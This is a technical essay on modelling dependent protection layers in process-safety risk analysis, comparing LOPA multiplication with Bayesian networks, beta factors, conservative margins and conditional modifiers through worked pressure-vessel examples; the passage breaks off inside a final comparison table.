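Each quantity in the network is a node with a list of possible states. An arrow runs from a parent node to a child node whose probabilities depend on the parent's state, and the arrows cannot form a loop. A node without parents, called a root node, has one probability for each of its states. Every other node has a conditional probability table, with a row for each combination of its parents' states.

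The simplest network for the vessel's trips has three nodes. "State of maintenance" is the root, with one arrow to "trip 1" and another to "trip 2". Suppose maintenance is good 90 percent of the time and poor the rest, a milder case than the earlier maintenance example:

| State of maintenance | Probability of this state | PFD of trip 1 | PFD of trip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
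| Poor | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Each trip still has an average PFD of 0.01 (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055). There is no arrow between the trips, which means that once the state of maintenance is known, a failure of one trip tells the engineer nothing more about the other. The probability of any full set of states is the product of each node's probability given its parents. Adding up the two sets in which both trips fail gives

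P(both fail) = 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.055 = 0.000325

The trips fail together 3.25 times in 10,000 demands instead of once, and the vessel bursts once in 308,000 years. The extra 2.25 is the covariance of the two PFDs, which can be calculated without a network. The diagram becomes useful as it grows. Suppose poor maintenance also affects the pressure regulator, whose failure starts the scenario. If the regulator fails 0.08 times a year under good maintenance and 0.28 times under poor, its average is still 0.1. With this extra arrow, the vessel bursts once in 116,000 years, because more of the demands now come under poor maintenance, when the trips are more likely to fail. A LOPA worksheet corresponds to the same diagram with no arrows from maintenance.

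### Translating a fault tree

Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give rules for turning any fault tree into a network:

- Each basic event becomes a root node with the same probability. If the event appears in several places in the tree, it still becomes only one node.
- Each gate becomes a child node, with arrows from its inputs.
- The table of an AND gate contains a 1 where all the parents have failed and a 0 everywhere else. The table of an OR gate contains a 1 wherever at least one parent has failed.

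For the two trips that read one transmitter, the root nodes are the transmitter and the remaining parts of each trip. The transmitter has an arrow to both trips, so the calculation counts its failure as a single event. The network gives a joint failure probability of 0.003049, the same as the fault tree.

Khakzad Rostami (2012), in *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches*, compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network on a system that feeds propane to a scrubbing column. The operators lose control of the feed if an automatic valve fails and nobody closes a manual valve. With the same probabilities for the seven basic events, both methods gave a 0.2720 probability of losing control. Both also gave the same components as the most useful to improve.

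Fault trees require their basic events to be independent, as writers who favour networks often point out, but an engineer can still account for a shared cause. One way is to add a common-cause event to the tree. Another is to solve the tree once for good maintenance and once for poor, then weight the results, but this soon becomes tedious because five such conditions with two states each would need 32 solutions. Bobbio and Portinale (2001) say in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees* that a network can drop several restrictive assumptions of fault trees, include various kinds of dependence, and support diagnosis.

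### From a failed trip back to its cause

Diagnosis means running the calculation against the direction of the arrows. Suppose a test shows that trip 1 has failed. Poor maintenance and a failure of trip 1 occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.055, or 0.0055, and trip 1 fails with probability 0.01 overall. Bayes' theorem divides the first figure by the second, so the probability of poor maintenance is now 55 percent. For trip 2 this gives

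0.55 × 0.055 + 0.45 × 0.005 = 0.0325

| What the test of trip 1 shows | Probability of poor maintenance | Probability that trip 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | 1% |
| Trip 1 works | 9.5% | 0.98% |
| Trip 1 has failed | 55% | 3.25% |

One failed test of trip 1 therefore more than triples the failure probability of the untouched trip 2. Repairing trip 1 does not bring that probability back down. If the site's maintenance is as likely to be poor as the failed test indicates, both trips fail together with probability 0.0017 after the repair, and the vessel bursts once in 60,000 years, more often than its target allows. On a LOPA worksheet, the repair would restore the original figure of one burst in a million years.

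The same kind of calculation can change which part an investigator suspects first. Portinale and Bobbio analysed an industrial controller with three parallel channels that vote on the output. Before any failure, a channel's input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than its output unit (10.6 against 9.3 percent). Once the whole controller has failed, the output unit is more likely to be faulty (20.4 against 17.2 percent), because the design has more redundancy on the input side. A fault tree contains the information needed for this, but the standard analysis stops at the probabilities of the cut sets.

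### More than two states

A fault tree treats a part as either working or failed. A node can have as many states as the engineer wants, and Khakzad Rostami used this to change the propane example. The operator now closes the manual valve only on hearing an alarm, which has three states:

| State of the alarm | Probability that the operator fails |
|---|---|
| Silent | 1 |
| Sounds although the automatic valve works | 0.07 |
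| Sounds after the automatic valve has failed | 0.01 |

The values were chosen to keep the operator's average failure probability at 0.2696, as before. Even so, the probability of losing control of the feed fell from 0.2720 to about 0.115. (The thesis also gives 0.1179, which does not fit its own tables.)

The average was misleading because the alarm is usually silent when the automatic valve works, and the operator's inaction then does no harm. The thesis's figures imply that the operator fails in only about 2 percent of the cases in which the automatic valve has failed. Multiplying the averages overstates the risk by a factor of 2.4, so this is a case of negative dependence. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, because a PFD in LOPA is the probability that a layer fails when it is needed, and a careful analyst would have used the 2 percent from the start.

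DiMaio, Scapinello and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Safety Barriers Degradation in the Risk Assessment*, used three states for the condition of a barrier: high, medium and low. They come from the Politecnico di Milano and the energy company Eni, and their case is a slug catcher, the vessel where an onshore plant first separates the gas and liquid arriving from offshore. Six barriers are meant to prevent a leak. For each one, monitoring data or incident counts give a score, the score gives the probabilities of the three states, and each state has its own failure probability. For two of the barriers:

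| | High | Medium | Low | Average failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system: probability of state | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 | |
| Control system: failure probability | 0.002 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Relief valves: probability of state | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 | |
| Relief valves: failure probability | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.41 |

The averages in the last column can be calculated from the other figures. The control system's average is about eight times its failure probability in good condition, and half of that average comes from the 1 percent chance that the system is in the low state. Using the relief valves' failure probability in good condition instead of their average would give a figure ten times too low.

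DiMaio and colleagues then updated the scores as if another year of operation had passed. Two barriers had improved and four had become worse, and the yearly probabilities of a flash fire, a pool fire and a jet fire each rose about fourfold. The reported probability of an explosion rose fortyfold, from 1 to 40 in ten million, but the 40 is probably a misprint for 4, since all four outcomes depend on the same leak probability.

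However, this network has no arrows between barriers and no parent that two barriers share. Its formula for the leak probability sums over all combinations of states, but without a common parent that sum equals the product of the barriers' averages. DiMaio and colleagues therefore improve the values they multiply, but still multiply them. They leave mutual dependencies to future work on whole plants. A bad year for maintenance would probably move several of the six barriers into the low state together, and the network would not account for this.

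### Many causes for one layer

A table doubles in size with every additional two-state parent. If ten conditions can each make a trip fail, its table has 1,024 rows, and no plant has data for all of them. The usual remedy is a noisy-OR table. It assumes that each cause, when present, disables the trip with its own probability c, independently of the other causes. A further value, the leak, covers causes that are not in the network:

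P(trip fails) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × ...

with one factor for each cause that is present. For one of the vessel's trips, suppose the leak is 0.005 and the values are 0.05 for poor maintenance, 0.02 for frost and 0.1 for dirty compressed air in the valve. Some rows of the resulting table are:

| Causes present | PFD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| Poor maintenance | 0.055 |
| Poor maintenance and frost | 0.074 |
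| All three | 0.166 |

Here the formula fills eight rows from four values, and with ten causes it would fill 1,024 rows from eleven. But it adds a new assumption to the table, that the causes act independently of each other. If poor maintenance includes leaving the pipe heating switched off, frost is far more dangerous in a badly maintained plant than the formula allows, and the engineer has to fill in those rows separately.

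Gates can also be noisy, meaning that the inputs determine only the probability of the output. Portinale and Bobbio consider a controller with two power supplies and a spare that it shares with other equipment. When both supplies are down, the spare is free 30 percent of the time, so the table entry for the probability that the controller loses power changes from 1 to 0.7.

In *Analysis of Independent Protection Layers and Safety Instrumented System*, Unnikrishnan, Shrihari and Siddiqui rebuilt a LOPA spreadsheet as a Bayesian network for an oil and gas separator that a pressure surge could burst. Before any credit for the automatic trip, the spreadsheet gave 0.0012 accidents per year against a limit of one in a million, so the trip needed a PFD of about 0.0008, which is SIL 3. They then added to the network a fire that could damage the cables and air pipes of both the control valve and the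 trip's shutdown valve. They gave the fire a probability of 0.02 and a 0.80 chance of causing that damage if it occurred. This raised the control layer's PFD from 0.10 to 0.105 and the accident frequency from 0.0012 to 0.0013 per year.

This change, which Unnikrishnan and colleagues call very minor, shows only a small part of the effect because the calculation sets the trip's PFD to 1. That is usual when working out how good the trip has to be, but it means that a cause that disables the trip cannot raise its PFD. If the trip's PFD were 0.0008, multiplication would give a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.0008, or 0.00008. But if a fire disables both valves with probability 0.02 × 0.80, they fail together at least 1.6 percent of the time, which is at least 200 times as often. On these figures, the separator would still be far from meeting its limit with a SIL 3 trip, and the company would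 have to protect the cables and pipes.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues also tried a noisy-AND table, in which the protection as a whole can fail even when some layers still work. With an assumed value of 0.6 for every layer, the table gives a 6.4 percent chance that the protection fails when no layer has failed. That is higher than most layers' own PFDs. They acknowledge that the values do not come from data.

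### Following the layers through time

The networks so far describe a single moment. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the nodes for successive moments, called time slices, and adds arrows from each slice to the next. If the same tables apply throughout, two slices are enough to define the whole network.

For the vessel, a dynamic network could track the state of maintenance from year to year. Suppose the probability of a poor year is 0.6 after a poor year and 0.044 after a good one, which keeps the long-run share of poor years at 10 percent. After trip 1 has failed its test, the probability of poor maintenance is 55 percent this year, 35 percent next year and 24 percent the year after. Trip 2's PFD falls from 3.25 percent to 2.25 and then 1.7 percent, so the effect of one failed test fades over several years unless a new result renews it.

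*Improving the Reliability of Safety Instrumented Systems Under Degradation* (2025) describes a dynamic network for three redundant valves, any one of which can stop the flow. Each valve works, has a known fault or has a hidden fault, which gives 27 combinations that the model groups into fewer states. A separate node records whether a test is starting, under way, ending or not taking place, and this determines which probability table the model uses to move to the next time slice.

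The simulation compared testing all three valves at once with testing only one on each occasion. During a simultaneous test, no valve can act for 20 hours, so their joint PFD is 1 for that time. When a crew tests only one valve, the other two stay in service. The average PFD was 0.0101 with simultaneous tests, about ten times the 0.00103 with alternating tests.

The paper lists a test interval of 2,190 hours for the valves, and 20 hours out of 2,190 is 0.0091, almost exactly the gap between the two results. Most of the gain therefore comes from keeping two valves in service during the test, whereas the earlier factor of 4/3 came from hidden faults that build up together. A plant that shuts down for its tests would gain little, because there are no demands on the valves while the process is stopped. The model also doesn't record which valve the crew has tested, so, as the paper acknowledges,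 the same valve might be tested repeatedly while a more worn one goes untested.

### Where do the numbers come from?

Every additional node needs probabilities, and few plants have the records to estimate them. Khakzad Rostami writes that the tables require a huge amount of data, which usually comes from experts. Experts can disagree enormously. DiMaio and colleagues asked eleven of them how many times a year the slug catcher would leak with no barriers, and the answers ranged from 0.14 to 100,000. The experts also estimated the leak frequency with one organisational barrier in good condition. Dividing each expert's second answer by the first gives a failure probability for that barrier, and the results range from one in a billion to 0.86. The network uses a single value of 0.31, which is an average weighted by each expert's job, experience and education.

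The four studies also do not check their results against accidents. DiMaio and colleagues compare theirs with Eni's existing method and find that both rate the risks as low, which is a weak test. Hans Pasman and William Rogers of Texas A&M University advocate the approach in *Bayesian networks make LOPA more effective, QRA more transparent and flexible* (2013). But in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* they concede that it is "virtually impossible" to validate the predicted risk of rare disasters by experiment, and that independent analysts can differ by orders of magnitude. They also describe a review by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for expressing confidence in a safety claim, five of which used Bayesian networks. For every method, Graydon and Holloway found a case in which its output was implausible. Those networks combined opinions about evidence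 rather than equipment failure probabilities, so the result applies most directly to nodes based only on judgement.

One reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the doubtful values to see whether the decision changes. For the vessel, suppose the average PFD of 0.01 is well established but the split between good and poor maintenance is a guess. If poor periods make up 10 percent of the time, the PFD in them cannot exceed 0.1 without pushing the average above 0.01. The joint failure probability is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, which just meets the target. If poor periods make up only 2 percent of the time, the PFD in them could be as high as 0.5. The joint probability could then reach 0.005, and the vessel would burst once in 20,000 years. The engineer should therefore spend less effort refining the PFD for ordinary neglect and more finding out whether the site has rare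 periods when almost nothing works.

A Bayesian network can also represent disagreement between experts. Khakzad Rostami added a node for two experts who gave different probability tables for the alarm, and gave the first a weight of 60 percent. The probability of losing control of the feed only rose from 0.115 to 0.116, so the disagreement was not worth settling in that case.

A second reply is to update the tables using near misses, which are far more common than accidents. Pasman and Rogers suggest counting the events over 20 or 30 years that could have led to a disaster, and recording how each one ended, for example in a shutdown, a small leak or a fire. If one plant has too few events, the counts can come from the whole industry. A two-stage calculation first estimates how much the rates vary between plants, then adjusts those rates to the plant's own record. Pasman and Rogers also recommend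 that an independent organisation review the finished study.

Updating corrects an estimate of a single layer's PFD much faster than an estimate of the dependence between layers. With yearly tests and a PFD of 0.01, a company with 100 pairs of trips like the vessel's would find about four failed trips a year, enough to correct a bad estimate of the PFD within a few years. It would find a pair with both trips failed about once in eight years if maintenance affects them as in the three-node network, and once in 25 years if they are independent. Even a company of that size would need decades of its own records to distinguish the two cases.

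## Do cautious order-of-magnitude values make up for ignored dependence?

Most companies will never have the records to measure how strongly two layers depend on each other. Some practitioners think this rarely matters, because LOPA's other simplifications overstate the risk. Analysts round PFDs up to a power of ten, assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously once in ten years, and give no credit to a layer that is only partly independent. If these simplifications make the calculated frequency a hundred times too high, and ignoring dependence makes it six times too low, the result still overstates the risk.

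The argument that cautious values make up for ignored dependence is good when the caution is in the initiating event or the assumed consequences. It is much weaker when the caution is in the PFDs of the dependent layers, and weakest for the most reliable layers.

### Beedle's buffer vessel

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, makes the case for caution in detail. He is a consultant at ABB and draws on 20 years of leading and auditing these studies. His example is a vessel that can overfill with liquid and burst, causing a fire that kills a worker. The company tolerates this once in a million years. The scenario can start in two ways:

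| | Level control loop fails | Operator error at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High-level alarm | no credit | 0.1 |
| Pressure control loop | no credit | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deaths per year without a trip | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00012 per year. To meet the target, the company needs a high-pressure trip with a PFD of 0.000001 / 0.00012, or 0.0083, which is SIL 2.

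When the level control loop fails, the alarm gets no credit because it is part of that loop. The pressure control loop gets none because it runs in the same control system. Beedle considers the second exclusion too strict. If the whole control system failed, most of the plant would probably shut down and the vessel would lose its feed. He thinks a fault that disabled only these two loops is extremely unlikely, provided their controllers are on separate input/output cards. Crediting the pressure loop with a PFD of 0.1 lowers the total to 0.00003 per year. The trip then needs a PFD of only 0.033, which is SIL 1.

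Beedle argues that if operators use the pressure loop to vent the vessel every six weeks, a hidden fault in the loop cannot last longer than that. On this basis, he calculates a PFD of about 0.01 for the loop, and with that value the vessel needs no SIL-rated trip.

He also finds caution in other inputs:

- If every control loop failed dangerously 0.1 times a year, a site with 200 loops would have such a failure every couple of weeks. Beedle has informally asked LOPA teams about their experience, and 0.1 is at the high end of what they report.
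- Many control failures are gradual drifts, which operators often have time to notice and correct.
- The worksheet assumes that the vessel bursts at 1.6 times its design pressure. Vessels built to the American ASME code can withstand three to four times their maximum working pressure.

Bridges and colleagues agree that the industry tends to overestimate risk, and they describe another source of caution. Suppose a layer with a PFD of 0.01 faces ten demands a year but is tested only once a year. LOPA multiplies 10 by 0.01 to get 0.1 accidents a year. With demands that frequent, accidents happen about as often as the layer breaks down, or 0.02 times a year, so LOPA overstates their frequency fivefold.

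Beedle recalculates the frequency of a death at the buffer vessel, with a SIL 2 trip in place, under five sets of assumptions. The strictest gives 1 in 100,000 per year and the most realistic gives 2.5 in a billion, which is 4,000 times lower. But unlike the worksheet, the strictest version doesn't account for the area usually being empty. The most realistic figure is 400 times lower than the worksheet's own result of one in a million.

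That figure also assumes independence, because it comes from multiplying the PFDs of the pressure loop (0.01), the relief valve (0.01) and the trip (0.0083). Suppose 1 percent of the trip's failures had a cause that also disabled the other two, such as a crew leaving isolation valves closed after a shutdown. The frequency would rise a hundredfold, to 2.5 in ten million. That would still meet the target, but at 4 percent the whole factor of 400 would be gone.

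Beedle writes that the margin from cautious inputs depends entirely on the process and that nobody can take it for granted. He does not want to change LOPA's rules, but he wants companies to consider alternatives before they buy a SIL 2 trip. At the buffer vessel, for example, a smaller pump impeller could make it impossible to reach a bursting pressure.

Both of the pressure vessel's trips received full credit, so the no-credit rule adds no margin for them. Any margin has to come from the failure probabilities assigned to the trips.

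### Why is caution in the trips worth less than it seems?

The figures in this part are arithmetic on assumed values, not field results. Suppose each of the vessel's two trips really has a PFD of 0.003, but the analyst claims 0.01:

| | PFD of each trip | Both fail, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed on the worksheet | 0.01 | 1 |
| True, if the trips are independent | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| True, with β at 5 percent | 0.003 | 1.58 |

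If the trips are independent, the claimed product is 11 times too high. With β at 5 percent, the true joint failure probability is

(0.95 × 0.003)² + 0.05 × 0.003 = 0.000158

which is above the claimed 0.0001. A small dependence has used up an elevenfold margin and left the claim too low by a factor of 1.6.

A cautious margin of 3.3 in each trip's PFD lowers the first term by a factor of 11, because that term is a square. It lowers the second term, β times a single PFD, by a factor of only 3.3, and the second term makes up nearly all of the total. If the trips had been only as good as claimed, they would have failed together 5.9 times in 10,000 demands. Because they are better than claimed, this figure is lower by a factor of 3.7.

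Even 3.7 may be too generous, because it depends on shared failures becoming rarer in the same proportion as the trips' own failures. If shared causes still disabled both trips as often as they would at a PFD of 0.01, the trips would fail together 5.1 times in 10,000 demands, only slightly less than 5.9.

The conclusion that the vessel is adequately protected is more reliable than the burst frequency in its worksheet, because the company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, ten times the claimed frequency. If the true PFDs are 0.003, β would have to exceed 33 percent before the vessel missed that target, compared with 9.2 percent if they are 0.01. Cautious PFDs can therefore keep a plant within its target even when the multiplied result is too low, provided that the design left a margin below the target.

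### How large a β can a margin absorb?

Let P be the claimed PFD of each layer and k the margin, so that the true PFD is P/k. The claimed product, P², is high enough if

(P/k)² + β × P/k ≤ P²

This leaves out the (1 − β)² correction to the first term, which makes the condition slightly too strict. Moving the first term to the right and multiplying both sides by k/P gives

β ≤ kP(1 − 1/k²)

The largest β that the margin can absorb is then:

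| Margin k in each layer | Claimed PFD 0.1 | Claimed PFD 0.01 | Claimed PFD 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no margin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 48% | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| 10 | 99% | 9.9% | 0.99% |

For two layers that each have a claimed PFD of 0.1, a margin of 3.3 offsets a β of about 30 percent, which is higher than any value Hauge and colleagues suggested for offshore equipment. If each claimed PFD is 0.01, the same margin offsets a β of only 3 percent. To offset the 12 percent they suggested for shutdown valves, each of these layers would have to be about 12 times better than claimed.

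Rounding alone cannot provide that much margin. Rounding up to the next power of ten gives a margin between 1 and 10, and if true PFDs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, half of all layers get less than 3.2. Rounding to the closest power of ten, which Bridges and colleagues recommend for stating a PFD honestly, gives no margin on average and can understate the PFD, for example by turning 0.02 into 0.01.

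Cautious values help more when they apply to something other than the two dependent layers. If the vessel's regulator actually fails 0.03 times a year instead of 0.1, the accident frequency falls by a factor of 3.3 whatever β is. With the same margin in each trip as well, the claim of one accident in a million years holds up to a β of about 11 percent. Assuming that the vessel always bursts has the same kind of effect. Beedle's argument is therefore stronger for the control loop and the bursting pressure than it would be for the PFDs of two similar trips.

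### Do generic failure data contain a margin?

Analysts usually take failure rates from shared databases such as OREDA, which pools equipment records from oil and gas companies. According to the 61508 Association, such databases tend to be conservative because they often include other failures besides random hardware failures. It also warns that rates for similar components can differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction, depending on site conditions. If a site's failure rate were three times the norm, a margin of 3.3 would shrink to 1.1.

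Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, quote average PFDs and 90 percent ranges from a database of process equipment. The last three columns of this table are arithmetic from those averages:

| Device | Average PFD | 90 percent range | PFD rounded up | Margin k | β that two such devices can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check valve | 0.0022 | 0.00029 to 0.0067 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
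| Spring-loaded relief valve | 0.0052 | 0.00013 to 0.023 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| Solenoid valve | 0.0028 | 0.00034 to 0.010 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| Motor-driven pump | 0.019 | 0.0019 to 0.060 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 51% |

Rounding up the PFD leaves ample room for dependence for the pump but almost none for the relief valve. Hauge and colleagues suggested a β of 11 percent for relief valves. With that β and the average PFD from the table, two relief valves would fail together with probability 0.00059, about six times the 0.0001 that results from multiplying their rounded values. The standard value for a pair of relief valves, 0.001, is high enough to cover this.

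Some listed values have turned out not to be cautious. An example table in the first LOPA textbook gave a relief valve a PFD of 0.001. The committee behind the 2015 CCPS guidelines later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. If the relief valve has ordinary isolation valves next to it, the committee requires a PFD of 0.1. The site can use a lower value only after it has installed a more reliable safeguard against closed isolation valves or shown by independent audit that staff leave one closed less than 0.5 percent of the time.

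*A Fuzzy Logic and Probabilistic Hybrid Approach to Quantify the Uncertainty* (2016) gives another reason for cautious inputs, which is that design specifications and manufacturers' data are often too optimistic. A margin that offsets this optimism cannot also offset dependence.

Generic data probably include some of the common-cause failures that the product leaves out, but this barely helps, because a failure rate for one device doesn't show which of its failures another device shared. Suppose each of the vessel's two trips fails on 100 of 10,000 demands, and a shared cause disables both trips on five of those demands. Each trip's PFD of 0.01 includes those five failures. Leaving them out would lower each PFD to 0.0095 and the product by only 10 percent, yet the same five events account for about 85 percent of the demands on which both trips fail.

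### Studies of uncertain inputs

Raymond Freeman, a consultant, has developed a way to calculate how uncertain a LOPA result is. His *Quantifying LOPA Uncertainty* (2012) addresses managers' questions, including how conservative LOPA is and whether it needs extra safety factors. He returned to the subject in *Simplified Uncertainty Analysis of LOPA Results* (2013). His method multiplies the variance of each input by the square of the result's sensitivity to that input, then adds these terms to get the variance of the result.

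In *General Method for Uncertainty Evaluation of Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Calculations*, Freeman applies the method to a trip that stops a gas compressor before liquid can reach it. The trip has a mean PFD of 0.0077, so on average it meets SIL 2. But the standard deviation is 0.0067, and the upper 95 percent limit is 0.0188, which is only SIL 1. A company that wanted 95 percent confidence could not claim a PFD of 0.01 for this trip, let alone assume that its true PFD was lower by a factor of 3.3.

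Almost all of this uncertainty comes from one part, the controller that cuts power to the compressor's motor. Freeman puts its most likely failure rate at 0.0013 per year but allows for rates up to 0.03, so the mean is 0.0105, eight times the most likely value. When a range is this lopsided, a typical value can be far from cautious. An engineer who entered only the most likely failure rate and test interval would calculate a PFD of 0.00066 for the controller, while Freeman's means give 0.0070.

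Freeman's β ranges from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 4 percent. His trip uses level sensors, for which SINTEF's standard estimate is now 10 percent, the top of his range. *Handling Uncertainty in LOPA and SIF Design* (2017) lists beta factors among the inputs for which data can be sparse or unrepresentative of the site.

Adding the variances also assumes that the errors in the inputs are independent. Bridges and colleagues doubt this for LOPA. They expect the errors to drift in the same direction, because the same management systems control the reliability of all the equipment and people at a site.

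Freeman's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a plant has two trips like his, made of the same parts, so that their PFD is uncertain but the same for both. The average probability that both fail is then the square of the mean plus the variance:

0.0077² + 0.0067² ≈ 0.000105

Multiplying the two means gives 0.00006, which is too low by a factor of about 1.8. Common-cause failures would come on top of this.

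### How do companies use up the margin?

If a company replaces the rounded PFD with a calculated value of 0.003 for each of the vessel's trips, the product falls to 9 in a million. The margin k is then 1, so it cannot offset any β above zero. With β at 5 percent, the true joint failure probability is 18 times the new product, compared with 1.6 times the old one. The more accurate PFDs make the product less accurate, so an engineer who uses them also needs a term for common causes.

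Other companies keep the rounded PFDs but add conditional modifiers, such as the probability that a leak ignites or that someone is nearby. King (2015), in *LOPA*, also from ABB, gives the modifiers from an actual worksheet:

- time at risk: 0.0027
- vessel fails: 0.1
- someone is present: 1.0
- leak ignites: 0.5

Multiplied together, the modifiers come to 0.000135, which reduces the risk by a factor of more than 7,000. A trip would have to be SIL 3 to achieve that, and would undergo close scrutiny. King suggests letting the combined value of all modifiers go no lower than 0.01, or at least examining lower values more closely.

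Leaving modifiers out can also lead to bad decisions. Beedle compares his buffer vessel, in a remote area, with a fired heater whose operator stands next to it during start-up. Without modifiers, the vessel's risk could appear 10 to 100 times too high relative to the heater's, and the company might spend money on the wrong one.

Modifiers can depend on the rest of the scenario, just as layers can. If the pressure vessel's alarm sends an operator to the vessel, someone will be nearby when it bursts, even if the area is empty 90 percent of the time. Bridges and colleagues describe an incident during a shift change, when two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were at the scene trying to solve the problem.

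Time at risk is even easier to get wrong. Suppose a batch reaction lasts eight hours but needs cooling to prevent a runaway during only two of them. An analyst who counts only the cooling failures that begin in those two hours will miss any earlier failure that nobody noticed and that lasts into the critical period. The modifier is valid only if someone checks the cooling before that period starts.

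Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 scenarios for one large client. The client had misused the modifiers for vessel rupture and for people being present roughly 90 percent of the time, and the one for time at risk essentially always. The reviewers already opposed modifiers, and one client cannot represent the industry. But the client's reason for using modifiers may be common. It had set limits of 1 in 100,000 per year for a single death and 1 in a million for several, and could meet them only by using modifiers. Among some 200 clients, Bridges and colleagues have usually seen modifiers used most where the limits are strictest.

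King also found inputs that had no margin. In one study, an alarm had the usual PFD of 0.1, although operators would have had only a few minutes to respond. Their manual called for checking some valves and listed the consequences as small and commercial, but the scenario could have killed up to 16 people. King thinks a PFD of 1 would have been more reasonable. Another study credited two cooling functions as separate layers, although both relied on the same temperature sensors.

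A single wrong modifier can cancel most of the caution in the vessel example. If the regulator's failure rate and each trip's failure probability are overstated by a factor of 3.3, the worksheet does not understate the risk until β exceeds about 11 percent. That limit falls to 0.8 percent if the analyst also enters 0.1 for the presence of people when the alarm sends an operator to the vessel.

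## When is multiplication good enough, and when is a fuller model needed?

Multiplication is good enough when the probability of any cause that could disable several layers at once is much lower than the product of those layers' PFDs. For the vessel's two trips, that product is 1 in 10,000. A shared cause with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would hardly change the result, but one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would make the product too low by a factor of about eleven. The process industry's main standard requires this kind of comparison but sets no numerical limit.

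### What the standards require

IEC 61511-1 has a clause on "preventing common cause, common mode and dependent failures". Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who has contributed to the US committee on the standard since 1994, reads it out in a 2025 podcast. The clause requires a company to assess its protection layers to ensure that the likelihood of such failures is "sufficiently low" compared with the overall integrity the layers need. The assessment must cover independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes, both among the layers and between them and the control system. One example in the clause's notes is process material that plugs both a relief valve and a trip's sensor.

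Engineers may normally make this assessment by judgement, but they must calculate the dependence if instruments alone have to reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10,000. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* explains that in such cases the company must first reconsider safer process designs and safeguards that don't rely on instruments, and then the common causes. The vessel's two trips alone fall short of this threshold, but if the alarm runs through the control system, all three layers count, and together they have to provide a factor of exactly 10,000.

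These requirements bind a company that follows the standard, but government regulations take precedence. IEC 61511-3 is only guidance. Its scope warns that the methods it illustrates, including LOPA, can give "non-conservative results" if users do not properly consider common causes and the independence of the layers, and it refers users to Annex J. The United States adopted the guidance unchanged as ANSI/ISA-61511-3-2018, and iTeh's *EN 61511-3:2017* (2017) describes the European version as identical.

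CCPS's 2001 textbook cautions that LOPA may be inappropriate for accidents with very severe consequences, which may need something closer to a full quantitative risk analysis. Severity is connected to dependence in practice because companies set the lowest tolerable frequencies for their worst accidents. Meeting those targets takes more or better layers, which makes the product of their failure probabilities more sensitive to any shared cause.

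### Can a rule screen out dependence?

Bridges and colleagues maintain that LOPA's arithmetic is valid and gives the risk to within an order of magnitude if users follow its rules. If the layers are not independent, they say, the analyst cannot use LOPA and needs an event tree or a fault tree. A stricter-sounding view is that LOPA is unsuitable wherever common-cause failure matters, because LOPA has no mathematical way to handle such failures. The two positions agree in principle that dependent layers need a fuller method, but they differ over how far to trust the people who decide which layers are dependent.

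Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* expresses less confidence than Bridges and colleagues that users follow the independence rule. It warns that common causes disqualify many safeguards as independent layers, and that novice teams sometimes miss this and accept risks they should not. Even experienced analysts can overlook a common cause or dismiss it as too unlikely to matter, and shared locations and people are hard to eliminate once found. Neither source gives an error rate, so both views rest on consultants' experience.

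Bridges and colleagues also weaken their own case, because they expect shared management systems to make the layers dependent, and no rule about separate sensors and valves can remove that dependence.

They support their distrust of results below 1 in 10,000 per year with a comparison from nuclear power. By their account, licensing studies that used event trees, fault trees and human reliability analysis predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or nearly one per thousand. Three of the eight are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check them, but the other five alone make meltdowns more than 500 times as frequent as predicted. The comparison does not show how much of this gap came from shared causes, but it suggests that switching to a fault tree will not fix the problem if the tree leaves out important causes.

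A rule works better if it accounts for how much protection the company claims. The standard lets a control system contribute at most two items to a scenario, either the initiating event and one layer, or two layers. Marszal says fault trees support this limit. Two layers that share only the central processor can still reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents them from reducing it by a factor of 1,000.

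Suppose a processor shared by all the layers fails with probability 0.001. Two layers with a PFD of 0.1 each then fail together with probability 0.0108, close to the product of their PFDs, 0.01. Three such layers fail together with probability 0.002, twice the product of their PFDs. A backup controller does not solve the problem, because it takes over only if the main controller's failure is detected.

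### Between multiplication and a full fault tree

An analyst who suspects a dependence has several options short of modelling the whole plant. The table applies them to the vessel's trips, assuming that β is 10 percent and that the trips are tested on the same day. Under those assumptions, the trips actually fail together 11.1 times in 10,000 demands, and the vessel bursts once in 90,000 years.

| Method | Joint failures per 10,000 demands | Vessel bursts once in | What it costs | Error it leaves |
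|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the PFDs | 1 | 1,000,000 years | Nothing extra | Ignores all dependence |
| Give trip 2 no credit | 100 | 10,000 years | Perhaps an unnecessary safeguard | Overstates the risk ninefold |
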